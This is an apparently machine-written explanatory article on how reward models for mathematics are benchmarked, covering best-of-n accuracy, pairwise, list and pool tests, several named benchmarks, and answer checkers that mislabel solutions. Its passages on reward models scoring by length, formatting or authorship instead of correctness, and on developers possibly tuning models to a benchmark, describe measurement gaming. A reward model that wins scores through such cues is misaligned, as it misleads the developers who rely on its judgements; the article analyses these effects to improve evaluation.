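# How reward-model benchmarks for mathematics work, and how best-of-n accuracy can mislead

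## What a reward model is asked to do in mathematics

A reward model is a program, usually itself a language model, that scores text written by another model. In mathematics, the text is a worked solution, and correct solutions should score higher than incorrect ones. Developers use the scores to choose among several attempts at a problem and to train the model that writes the attempts. To benchmark a reward model, a tester has it score solutions already known to be right or wrong, then counts how often the correct ones score higher. The best-known measure is best-of-n accuracy, which is how often the highest-scored of n attempts is correct.

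The model that writes the solutions is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a language model that takes a problem and the steps so far and produces a next step. Many papers call the policy the "generator" and the reward model the "verifier".

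A short program can check a solution to a mathematics problem by comparing its final answer with a reference answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that automatic checks work only on problems with a known reference answer, and that most of them return only a pass or fail at the end. A reward model scores solutions without the reference answer. In a benchmark, the tester withholds that answer from the model and uses it only to mark the solutions.

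### Four attempts at one problem

Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month. He replaces it with Netflix for 10 dollars and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each but are 20% cheaper together. How much does he save each month? The bundle costs 16 dollars and all three services cost 26, so he saves 34 dollars.

The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Attempt A in the table is a wrong solution that overlooks the word "each". The solution and its two scores come from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024). Attempts B, C and D and their scores are hypothetical.

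| Attempt | How it prices the bundle | Final answer | Score read off the last token | Score from a written verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 dollars, overlooking "each" | 42 (wrong) | 0.999 | 0.0015 |
| B | 16 dollars | 34 (right) | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| C | 20 dollars, forgetting the discount | 30 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| D | 8 dollars, in other words than A | 42 (wrong) | 0.97 | 0.01 |

### How a score comes about

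A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. The hidden state at the last token can contain information from the whole problem and solution, so developers attach a small classifier there and train it on attempts whose final answers they have already checked. In *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving*, Jie, Luong and colleagues (2023) apply a linear classifier to the last token's hidden state and return the solution with the highest "correct" score. Researchers call this kind of model discriminative because it scores a solution without giving reasons.

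A generative reward model scores a solution using the language model's ordinary ability to continue a text. In the simplest version, Zhang and colleagues append the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to the solution and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. In the fuller version, the model writes a step-by-step check of the solution before it answers "Yes" or "No". They sample 32 such checks and average the probabilities of "Yes". In the printed check for attempt A, the model recomputes the bundle at 16 dollars, marks the step as incorrect and answers "No".

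The researchers picked that example themselves, so it is thin evidence, and the other one they show is less dramatic. For a wrong solution to a problem about the equation of a line, the discriminative model gave 0.827 and the generative one 0.438. Even 0.438 is good enough for choosing among attempts if the correct attempts at the same problem score higher, because only the order matters. Liu and colleagues find that generative reward models generally do better but need more computation and are harder to train. Some generative judges have had no special training, and a developer just prompts a general language model to grade. Some only compare solutions. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) separates pointwise scoring, where each solution gets its own score, from pairwise scoring, where the model reads two solutions and names the better one.

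Both scores in the table apply to a whole solution, so the models that produced them are outcome reward models. A process reward model scores each step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained one on about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. To rank whole solutions, they multiplied the step probabilities, which gives the model's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Suppose the five sentences of attempt A score 0.99, 0.20, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.99. The product is 0.16. The researchers also tried taking the lowest step score, here 0.20, and found that the product worked best. But multiplying lowers the scores of longer solutions even when their steps score the same. At 0.95 a step, a four-step solution scores 0.81 and a ten-step one 0.60. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*,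 use the score at the final step instead. A process reward model's benchmark result therefore depends partly on the rule for turning step scores into a single score.

### Selection and training

Selection does not change the policy. The policy writes n attempts, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. In the table, attempt A has the highest discriminative score but a wrong answer, while attempt B has the highest generative score and the right answer, so the user gets a correct answer only with the generative scores.

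In training, the scores change the policy. One common method has the policy write a group of attempts, subtracts the group's average score from each, and adjusts the policy so that attempts above the average become more likely. The discriminative scores average 0.83, which puts attempt A at +0.17, D at +0.14, B at +0.12 and C at −0.43. This round of training would therefore encourage the misreading of "each" slightly more than the correct solution. A plain check of the final answer would have given 1 to B and 0 to the rest, putting B at +0.75 and the others at −0.25. A scoring error in training can affect every later attempt, whereas one in selection affects a single answer.

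In some of their experiments, Uesato and colleagues used a simpler loop, repeatedly training the policy to imitate the highest-scored of 96 attempts. With a process reward model, they chose among 96 candidates for each step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formalizes the difference between outcome and step rewards. An outcome reward is zero everywhere except at the last token, whereas step rewards arrive at the end of every step and give more information about where a solution went wrong.

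Learned scores can be useful in training even when reference answers exist. If attempt B were removed from the table, a check of final answers would give every remaining attempt a 0. No attempt would score above the average, so the policy would learn nothing from the problem. Gan and colleagues use their process reward model only in this case and rely on the answer check otherwise.

### Pass rate, pass@n, majority vote and best-of-n accuracy

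The pass rate, written p, is the share of a policy's attempts at a problem that are correct. Here it is 25%. The average pass rate over all the problems in a set is pass@1, the expected accuracy of a single attempt.

Pass@n measures whether at least one of n attempts is correct. Attempt B is correct, so the problem counts as solved under pass@4. A selector that never erred would reach the pass@n score, which is the highest any selector can achieve.

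Majority vote, or maj@n, takes the most common final answer, without using a reward model. Two of the four attempts end in 42, so the vote returns 42, which is wrong. Voting works when correct attempts agree and errors scatter over many different answers, so it can fail if many attempts share the same misreading.

Best-of-n accuracy, also written BoN or rm@n, is the percentage of problems for which the highest-scored of n attempts is correct, often averaged over repeated draws of n attempts per problem. On this problem, the generative scores select a correct attempt, but the discriminative scores do not.

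### Four kinds of test

The simplest benchmark pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one and checks which gets the higher score. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct solution scores higher. Liu and colleagues describe RewardBench, the first comprehensive benchmark for reward models, as a set of prompts, each with a chosen response and a rejected one. Attempt B, the correct one, can be paired with each of the three wrong attempts. The discriminative scores put B above C but below A and D, for a pairwise accuracy of one third, while the generative scores get all three pairs right.

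A list test is stricter than a pairwise test because one correct solution has to outscore every one of several incorrect ones. One-to-many accuracy is the share of lists where this happens. The discriminative scores rank the correct solution higher in a third of the pairs but still fail the list, because at least one incorrect solution scores higher.

For a pool test, the tester keeps a larger number K of scored and labelled solutions per problem, draws samples of n from them, and computes best-of-n accuracy. Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions per problem and drew many samples from them. A sample from a pool may contain several correct solutions or none, whereas pairs and lists always contain a correct solution because the tester put one there.

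The remaining kind of test measures whether a model can find where a solution goes wrong. *ProcessBench* (2024) requires a model to identify the earliest wrong step or declare every step correct. Attempt A shows why the test uses the earliest error. Its second sentence wrongly prices the bundle at 8 dollars. It then adds 10 and 8 to get 18, and subtracts 18 from 60 to get 42. Both calculations are arithmetically correct but depend on the wrong price, so it is debatable whether those steps count as "correct", while there is much less room to disagree about where the first error occurs.

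### The problem sets

Most of the evidence on these tests comes from a handful of collections.

- GSM8K holds about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released it, and its test portion has 1,319 problems.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, in seven subjects and with difficulty marks from 1 to 5. It dates from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021).
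- MATH500 is a random selection of 500 from the 5,000 test problems in MATH. Lightman and colleagues moved the other 4,500 into their training data and kept these for evaluation.
- OlympiadBench, by He, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *OlympiadBench*, contains 8,476 olympiad and Chinese college-entrance problems in English and Chinese, 6,142 of them in mathematics and the rest in physics. Evaluations may use far fewer: *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025) works with 675.
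- AIME is an invitational exam for strong American high-school students. Each paper has 15 questions with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, and the two papers of 2024 make a set of 30, where one problem moves the score by more than three percentage points.

### How best-of-n became the customary measure

Cobbe and colleagues used a reward model, which they called a verifier, as part of a system for solving math word problems. They trained a policy briefly on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer, and trained the verifier on the labelled solutions. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each new problem and returned the one with the highest score. A 6-billion-parameter model using this procedure slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, a gain they estimated was equivalent to a roughly thirtyfold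 increase in model size. The accuracy they reported measured the policy and verifier together. They also reported test@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N guesses, which later papers call pass@n.

Lightman and colleagues used the same procedure to evaluate reward models. They kept one fixed policy for all the large reward models, did not try to improve it, and ranked the reward models by how often the top-scored solution had the right final answer. Since every reward model chose from the same solutions, any difference in accuracy had to come from how they chose. On MATH500, their outcome reward model was slightly more accurate than majority voting. Their process reward model was much more accurate than both, at 78.2%.

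In 2026 Gan and colleagues still reported best-of-n accuracy on MATH500, averaged over five values of n from 8 to 128, alongside pass@1. They ran each reward model on attempts from six policies. On the same 500 problems, their own reward model reached 61.2% when it chose among solutions by LLaMA3 70B and 84.1% when it chose among solutions by Qwen3 4B. The two policies had a pass@1 of 43.6% and 77.4% respectively, so most of the gap existed before the reward model scored anything.

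## Choosing the candidate solutions: pairs, lists and pools

A tester can remove the policy from the comparison by having every reward model score the same stored solutions. The result then depends on which solutions the tester stored. If the correct ones differ from the incorrect ones in length, layout or authorship, a reward model can rank them well without evaluating the mathematics. The main benchmarks differ mostly in how well they exclude these differences, called style cues.

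### RewardBench: a human solution against a model's error

The mathematics part of *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has 447 pairs of solutions. In each pair, the correct solution comes from human-written reference answers, and the incorrect one is a faulty GPT-4 attempt from PRM800K, the collection of step judgements used to train Lightman and colleagues' process reward model. The benchmark measures pairwise accuracy, and random scoring gives 50%.

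In their main tables, Lambert and colleagues combine this result with the result on 984 pairs of working and faulty computer code to give a "Reasoning" score, in which mathematics and code count equally. A Reasoning score of 90 could therefore mean 99 in mathematics and 81 in code, or the reverse, so anyone choosing a reward model for mathematics needs the separate mathematics score.

By the end of 2024 that figure no longer separated good reward models, because many scored above 95%. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, found two faults in the design. The correct and incorrect solutions look different, and each problem has only one comparison. People wrote the correct solutions, and people often skip steps that a language model usually spells out. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training mathematics models, notes that the human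 solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed. A reward model that gave high scores to terse textbook prose and low scores to everything else would do very well on these pairs, but it would be useless for choosing among a policy's attempts, which are all written by a model.

### RewardMATH: one correct solution against nine errors

Kim and colleagues built RewardMATH to remove both faults. It covers 483 of the MATH500 problems. Each has one correct solution, a GPT-4 rewrite, and nine incorrect solutions from a range of models. The main measure is one-to-many accuracy, the share of problems where the correct solution outscores all nine incorrect ones. Random scoring gives 10%.

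This rule treats ranking the correct solution second the same as ranking it last, so the project page for RewardMATH adds a second measure, mean reciprocal rank. The tester ranks the ten solutions by score, divides 1 by the rank of the correct one, and averages the results over all problems. First place is worth 1, second place 0.5 and last place 0.1. Suppose two reward models both rank the correct solution first on 20% of problems. On the rest, one always ranks it second and the other always ranks it last. Their accuracies are equal, but their mean reciprocal ranks are 0.60 and 0.28. Random scoring gives about 0.29.

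The same reward models did far worse on RewardMATH than on RewardBench. The table gives 2024 scores from *AceMath*, which took some of them from the RewardMATH paper. The two middle columns are calculated from the RewardBench score.

| Reward model | RewardBench pairs (%) | Lowest list score those pairs allow (%) | List score if comparisons were independent (%) | Actual RewardMATH score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
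| ArmoRM | 98.70 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 20.50 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.87 | 71.8 | 75.1 | 22.15 |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 94.90 | 54.1 | 62.4 | 37.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 95.97 | 63.7 | 69.1 | 68.53 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.52 | 0 | 11.3 | 51.34 |

The ranking of the models changes too. ArmoRM has the best pair score of the five and the worst list score. In the results on the RewardMATH project page, a small model called Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, which ranks near the top on RewardBench, ranks below the model that came last on RewardBench.

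### How much of the fall is arithmetic

A list is harder than a pair even when the reward model judges each error equally well, because the model must get nine comparisons right instead of one. If the comparisons were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 95% would give a list accuracy of 0.95^9, or about 63%. That drop would not mean the reward model had become worse at comparing solutions.

However, the nine comparisons on one problem are not independent. They all involve the same correct solution, so if the reward model underrates that solution, it tends to lose several of them. Incorrect solutions can also contain similar errors. In the cable problem, attempts A and D share a misreading, and a reward model that misses it in one will probably miss it in the other. With random scoring, the correct solution wins each comparison half the time. If the comparisons were independent, it would win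 all nine about 0.2% of the time (0.5^9), but it actually ranks first in a list of ten 10% of the time.

Shared losses of this kind raise the list score because they affect fewer problems. Suppose there are 100 problems with nine pairs each, and a reward model loses 45 of the 900 pairs, or 5%. If it loses all nine pairs on each of five problems, it fails only five lists and its list score is 95%. If every loss is on a different problem, it fails 45 lists and scores 55%, the lowest score possible with 45 losses. In general, the list score is at least 1 − 9(1 − p), where p here is pairwise accuracy on the same nine errors per problem. The third column of the table applies this formula.

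Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B scored almost exactly what independent comparisons would give. That is enough to explain its fall of 27 points, although two opposite effects could have cancelled out. If ArmoRM had judged the RewardMATH errors as accurately as the RewardBench ones, it would have scored at least 88%, but it scored 20.5%. It failed 79.5% of the lists and must have lost at least one pair in each, so it lost at least 8.8% of all pairs, compared with 1.3% on RewardBench. The RewardMATH comparisons must therefore be much harder for this model. The same holds for Skywork-Reward and Internlm2-7b, which also scored below the minimum implied by their RewardBench results.

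The arithmetic does not establish the cause, because RewardMATH replaced the human solution and the single GPT-4 error at the same time, and the two benchmarks do not cover exactly the same problems. The most likely explanation is that the change removed a style cue, since a GPT-4 rewrite looks much more like the other candidates than a human solution does. But the new errors may also be subtler. Kim and colleagues conclude from further experiments that similar-looking candidates and multiple comparisons both make a benchmark more reliable.

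Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, a process reward model, was an exception. It ranked last of the five models on RewardBench but second on RewardMATH, with a list score far above the independent estimate. *AceMath* suggests that human solutions may lack the reasoning steps that this model scores. If so, the same cue that raised ArmoRM's score lowered Skywork's, and a developer who relied on RewardBench would have rejected the better of the two models for ranking machine-written solutions.

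### The shared author of RewardMATH's correct solutions

RewardMATH may also let reward models identify correct solutions by their style, because every correct solution is a GPT-4 rewrite while the incorrect ones come from many models. A reward model that favors GPT-4's way of laying out a solution would have an advantage on every problem, and one trained mostly on other models' solutions might be at a disadvantage.

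The low scores of 2024 suggest that few reward models benefited much from GPT-4's style. If that style were enough to win, ArmoRM would not have failed four lists in five. There is also some evidence that the lists measure mathematical ability. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) tested eight open models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families and found a correlation of 0.83 between their own accuracy on MATH and their RewardMATH scores. The sample is small, though, and stronger models might also be better at recognising GPT-4's prose.

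A direct check would be to have GPT-4 rewrite the nine incorrect solutions too, with instructions to keep the mistakes. If a reward model's score then fell, differences in authorship had been raising it. A simpler check, which works for any benchmark, is to rank the candidates by length alone, first from shortest to longest and then from longest to shortest. If either ranking beats random scoring by a wide margin, length helps identify the correct solution.

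### RM-Bench: the same pair in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) controls for authorship by using GPT-4o to write both solutions in each pair. GPT-4o was sampled several times on problems from MATH, and one correct and one incorrect solution were kept for each problem. One problem asks for the domain of tan(arccos(x²)). The correct solution excludes x = 0, where arccos(x²) equals π/2 and the tangent is undefined. The incorrect one follows the same plan under similar headings but excludes x² = 1 instead, so a reward model's scores have to depend on that one condition. Pan and colleagues say a benchmark for reasoning should test, among other things, whether a reward model gives clearly different scores to solutions with similar wording but different meaning.

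GPT-4o then produced each solution in three styles: the original with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type, a plain-text version, and a short summary. Within each style, correct and incorrect solutions are close in length. In mathematics, the short versions average 319 tokens when correct and 321 when incorrect, the plain versions 500 and 504, and the formatted versions 720 for both. The paper's counts do not quite match, since it reports drawing 447 mathematics prompts and dropping some of them, yet lists 529 finished items.

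Each problem has a correct and an incorrect solution, each written in three versions, which gives nine comparisons. Normal accuracy is the average over the three comparisons in which both solutions have the same style. Easy accuracy is the average over the three in which the correct solution is longer or more formatted, and hard accuracy over the three in which the incorrect one is. Random scoring gives 50% on all three measures. These mathematics scores are from 2024. The last rows show two reward models from the Tülu family that were trained on different preference data.

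| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 75.49 | 71.64 | 66.98 | 71.37 |
| Internlm2-20b-reward | 64.90 | 68.18 | 67.42 | 66.83 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.59 | 65.91 | 28.36 | 60.62 |
| Tülu 13B, Chatbot Arena data | 88.09 | 50.91 | 13.93 | 50.98 |
| Tülu 13B, Nectar data | 32.14 | 47.76 | 63.64 | 47.85 |

The two Tülu models have similar averages, both close to chance, but opposite biases. The Chatbot Arena model nearly always scores the longer or more formatted solution higher, whether or not it is correct. The Nectar model tends to score the shorter one higher, so the "easy" comparisons are harder for that model. Averaging over styles hides both biases, and a test with a style mismatch in only one direction would have made one of these models look excellent.

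On RM-Bench, Skywork-Reward strongly favours long, formatted solutions. The correct solution in RewardBench is usually the shorter one, so this preference should have lowered the model's score there, yet it scored the correct solution higher in 96.87% of the pairs. Some other feature of the human solutions or of the GPT-4 errors must have helped it, or the errors were easy to spot. Its normal accuracy of 65.91% on RM-Bench is probably a better guide to how often it can tell a correct solution from a similar wrong one. Both figures come from single pairs, so the gap between them isn't caused by comparing more candidates at once.

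A small difference between easy and hard accuracy is a good sign only if normal accuracy is also high. Style has almost no effect on Internlm2-20b, but the model still gets about a third of its pairs wrong. *Reward Under Attack* found a similar combination in process reward models for mathematics. Rewording a correct solution hardly changed its grade, but the models often missed reasoning that the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

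RM-Bench controls length and Markdown. Liu, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other features could matter, including stock phrases such as "think step by step". They also warn that a reward model built on GPT-4o might favour GPT-4o's prose. GPT-4o wrote both sides of every pair, so that preference should largely cancel out. The errors also all come from GPT-4o, which is a more serious limit. A reward model may do well on GPT-4o's mistakes and badly on those of a weaker or much newer policy.

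Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues extended the idea to existing benchmarks in *reWordBench* by changing the inputs in ways that preserve their meaning or the correct ranking. They suspect that part of the recent gains on standard benchmarks comes from overfitting. A developer can run this kind of test on any stored set of pairs, since the labels stay the same.

### RewardBench 2: new questions and three errors

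Most of these benchmarks reuse problems from MATH, which many developers also train on. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) instead takes its 183 mathematics prompts from previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The prompts range from middle-school geometry and physics to college calculus and chemistry. Each has one correct and three incorrect solutions, so random scoring gives 25%. The researchers first labelled the solutions by majority voting, then checked every item by hand. The incorrect solutions contain errors that models made without being asked to.

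Several of the reward models from 2024 appear in the results, alongside general language models that act as judges. These mathematics scores date from June 2025:

| Model | Kind | RewardBench 2 mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | judge | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | judge | 74.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | trained reward model | 70.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | trained reward model | 69.9 |
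| ArmoRM | trained reward model | 66.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | judge | 65.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | trained reward model | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | judge | 53.4 |

ArmoRM scores 66.1% here, up from 20.5%, but it has to beat only three incorrect solutions instead of nine, which gives it far fewer chances to go wrong. Its RewardBench score is a fairer comparison. If ArmoRM lost 1.3% of pairs here, as it did on RewardBench, it would score at least 96% against three incorrect solutions, so it again falls far short. The new questions, some of them much harder, could explain the shortfall without any style cue.

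The benchmark has 183 problems, so each counts for 0.55 percentage points. Skywork-Reward-Gemma's 70.5% and INF-ORM's 69.9% differ by a single problem. The standard error near 70% is about 3.4 percentage points, so the benchmark can separate Gemini 2.5 Flash from ArmoRM but cannot reliably rank the trained reward models that score near 70%.

Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the old and new versions correlated less for other developers' reward models than for their own. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the first version. The same risk now applies to the second. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) both use RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, so developers in 2026 were still comparing new methods on candidates from 2024 and 2025. The policies in use in 2026 wrote better solutions than the models that generated those candidates, and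 their remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot.

### PPE: 32 samples for each prompt

The correctness section of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) uses pools, which keep whatever mixture of correct and incorrect solutions the policies produced. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes 2,555 prompts from MATH and four other benchmarks with checkable answers. Each prompt has 32 responses, 81,760 in all, each labeled right or wrong. The four policies were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, which were small or inexpensive models even in 2024.

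A tester can also build pairs and lists from a pool. If 12 of the 32 responses are correct, they form 240 pairs with the 20 incorrect ones. To make lists, the tester can group each correct response with several incorrect ones. The tester can also draw samples of n responses and compute best-of-n accuracy. Random selection would succeed on 37.5% of draws for this problem, but that rate varies between problems, so a best-of-n score is hard to interpret unless the pass rate is reported with it.

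A reward model can still use authorship as a cue if one problem's pool mixes policies of unequal strength. Suppose a pool has 20 solutions from a strong policy, 16 of them correct, and 20 from a weak one, 4 of them correct. A reward model recognises the strong policy's style, scores all of that policy's solutions above the weak policy's, and otherwise scores at random. It ranks the correct solution above the wrong one in 80% of pairs. In best-of-n selection it nearly always picks a solution from the strong policy, so its accuracy approaches 80%, even though half the solutions in the pool are wrong. Given only the strong policy's solutions, it would rank 50% of pairs correctly, and its best-of-n selections would be no better than random.

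Taking all of a problem's candidates from one policy removes this cue, but the result is then only shown to hold for that policy. Mixing policies, as AceMath-RewardBench does with eight models, makes the result less dependent on one model's style but brings the cue back. A tester with a mixed pool can get both benefits by computing scores separately for each policy and comparing them with the overall score.

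### When a judge gives equal scores

Language models used as judges often give several solutions the same score because they mark out of five or ten, whereas trained reward models return long decimals and almost never tie. RewardMATH requires the correct solution to score higher than every incorrect one, so a tie with an incorrect solution counts as a failure. Kim and colleagues found that most judges scored close to zero because they gave all ten solutions the same mark. The GPT-4 models did better, and GPT-4o reached 25.98%, compared with 72.50% on RewardBench.

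A score near zero is worse than the 10% from random scoring. It means that the judge does not rank correct solutions and errors at all, not that it ranks errors higher. The choice of rule can change the result considerably. Suppose a judge marks the four attempts at the cable problem, of which only B is correct, and gives 5 to A, B and D and 3 to C.

- If B must outscore every error, the judge gets 0 for this problem.
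- If the tester picks at random among the top marks, it gets one third on average.
- If the tester counts pairs and treats ties as losses, it also gets one third, because B beats only C.
- If each tied pair earns half a point, it gets two thirds.

Mean reciprocal rank also needs a rule for ties, because if ten solutions get equal marks, the correct one could rank anywhere from first to tenth. For selection, picking at random among the tied solutions is closest to real use, because a user with several top-marked solutions still has to take one. The strict rule is useful for finding judges that cannot tell solutions apart, provided the tester also reports how often ties occur. Averaging several runs of the judge, or using the probability of "Yes" as a score, breaks many ties.

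Asking the judge to name the best solution avoids ties, but it changes the task, because the judge can compare the solutions side by side. Malik and colleagues tried both a choice among four solutions and a separate rating for each, and reported the result from whichever method each judge did better on. Their judge scores are therefore best cases, and two judges in the table may have done different tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.4%, well below the 81.1% of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gap is hard to explain by mathematical ability and may reflect how Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the prompts.

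RewardBench 2 also has a subset named "Ties", made up of 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. For example, correct answers with scores of 0.90 and 0.80 and an incorrect one at 0.50 would meet both conditions. *Beyond Rubrics* leaves this subset out, which reduces the benchmark from 1,865 prompts to 1,763. Anyone comparing overall RewardBench 2 averages should check that both include Ties.

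### Which format to use

| Format | Scores per problem | Random result | What it measures | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair in matched styles (RM-Bench) | 2 for one pair, 6 for all styles | 50% | Whether the reward model detects an error, and how far style sways it | Finding out why a reward model fails, or checking a new version for a known bias |
| List (RewardMATH, RewardBench 2) | 10 or 4 | 10% or 25% | Whether any of several errors outscores a correct solution | Comparing reward models when the policy is undecided |
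| Pool (PPE) | 32 | The pass rate | How well the reward model selects from what certain policies write | Choosing a reward model for a known policy |

RewardBench's mathematics pairs are now of little use except as a quick test for broken code. A reward model that scores near 50% on them probably has a fault in its prompt format or scoring. A model that scores 98% may be good, or it may only recognise human prose.

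The choice between a list and a pool depends mainly on the policy. A list always contains exactly one correct solution. If the policy solves 90% of its problems, nearly all the solutions in most of its samples are correct, so the list tests a situation that rarely occurs. If the policy solves 10%, a list of one correct solution and nine errors is close to a typical sample, apart from where the solutions come from. A developer who already has the policy can sample a pool from it instead of guessing how well a list matches its output, but must then label every solution.

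The reward model doesn't receive the reference answer in any of these formats. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out that existing reward benchmarks test preferences between responses, while large reasoning models are often trained by comparing an output with a known answer. A model that makes this comparison is an answer checker and needs a separate test.

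## Labelling solutions as right or wrong: answer extraction and equivalence checking

Pairs, lists and pools all need solutions already marked right or wrong. With thousands of solutions, testers leave most of this work to an answer checker, which checks only the final answer. Checkers sometimes mark a correct answer wrong (a checker false negative) or a wrong answer correct (a checker false positive). Either mistake can make a reward model lose credit for a good choice or gain credit for a bad one, and the final score doesn't show when this has happened.

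### The five stages of a checker

A typical checker runs its tests in order of how much compute they need, starting with the least. It extracts the final answer, tidies the text, and compares it with the reference character by character. If the strings differ, it compares them as mathematical expressions. Some checkers then pass any answer that still doesn't match to a language-model judge. Each row of the table shows a correct answer that can fail at one stage.

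| Stage | Reference answer | Correct answer that can fail | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the answer | A maximum and the points where it occurs | Both parts, in separate boxes | The program reads only the last box |
| Normalise the text | 2 km | 2,000 m | Removing the units leaves 2 and 2,000 |
| Compare strings | 1/2 | 0.5 | The characters differ |
| Compare symbolically | 0 ≤ x < 2 | [0, 2) | An inequality can't be subtracted from an interval |
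| Ask a judge | 3 and 7, in either order | 7 and 3 | The judge treats the order as part of the answer |

A later stage often matches a correct answer that an earlier one missed. For instance, symbolic comparison treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. Extraction errors are harder to correct because the later stages compare the wrong text.

Policies are usually instructed to put the final answer in a box, using a LaTeX command, and many checkers read only the last box. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for a maximum and the points where it occurs. In all eight attempts, Qwen3-8B boxed the correct maximum and then the correct set of points, but the checker marked all eight wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the extraction method alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

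Normalisation removes spaces, dollar signs, closing full stops and sometimes units. Errors at this step cause a large share of the failures recorded in *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026). Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and ran the results through four checkers, so every rejection is a proven false negative and no marking by hand is needed. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites in the answer forms they are meant to handle. Two of the four were settings of the same program, Math-Verify, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. In Math-Verify's default LaTeX setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. For example, it would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop.

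About two fifths of Xin's reference answers were synthetic. Without them, acceptance rates range from 57.5% to 88.3% and the top two checkers swap places, although Xin describes the order as preserved. The rates are also measured on artificial rewrites, which can include faults that a given policy never triggers. For example, a checker's trouble with a final full stop doesn't matter if the policy never ends its answers with one. The rates are therefore useful for finding bugs, but they are poor estimates of how many of a policy's solutions are mislabelled.

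Checkers that compare answers as strings can reject a correct answer because it is written as a decimal instead of a fraction. The string-based checker in Xin's audit rejected 25.4% of answers rewritten between these two forms, and 35.1% of rewritten square roots. Some checkers therefore also compare numerical values, with a tolerance for rounding, but this tolerance can make them accept wrong answers. A checker with a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. When Xin tested answers that were off by one, this checker rejected all of them below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 up. AIME answers are at most 999, so this fault can't affect them.

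For symbolic comparison, most checkers rely on SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The program turns both answers into expressions, subtracts one from the other and simplifies. If the result is zero, the answers are equal. The weak point is turning the text into an expression. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, give the example of −4ni and −4in, which failed to match because the letters were in a different order and one imaginary unit was in upright type. The program may also crash or time out. Xin's SymPy-based checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, including every set, but was right about all the others. Recording "no verdict" as "wrong" turns each unjudged rewrite into a false negative.

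A judge model takes the problem, the reference answer and the solution, and outputs whether the final answers agree. When Yan and colleagues withheld the reference answer, the accuracy of the judge Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. GPT-4o was right about 94.8% of numerical answers overall, but only 87.1% of those with several values. Judges often rejected correct answers of this kind because the values were in a different order from the reference.

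### How often rules reject correct answers

Studies report checker errors as precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi, citing *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), report that rule-based checkers in mathematics reach a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. At that recall, the checkers label 7% to 14% of correct answers as wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* also found that these false negatives become more common as policies get stronger.

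Other studies report errors as a share of all responses or of rejected responses, which makes their results look more or less similar than they are. Three recent studies give enough detail to compare their error rates using the same denominator.

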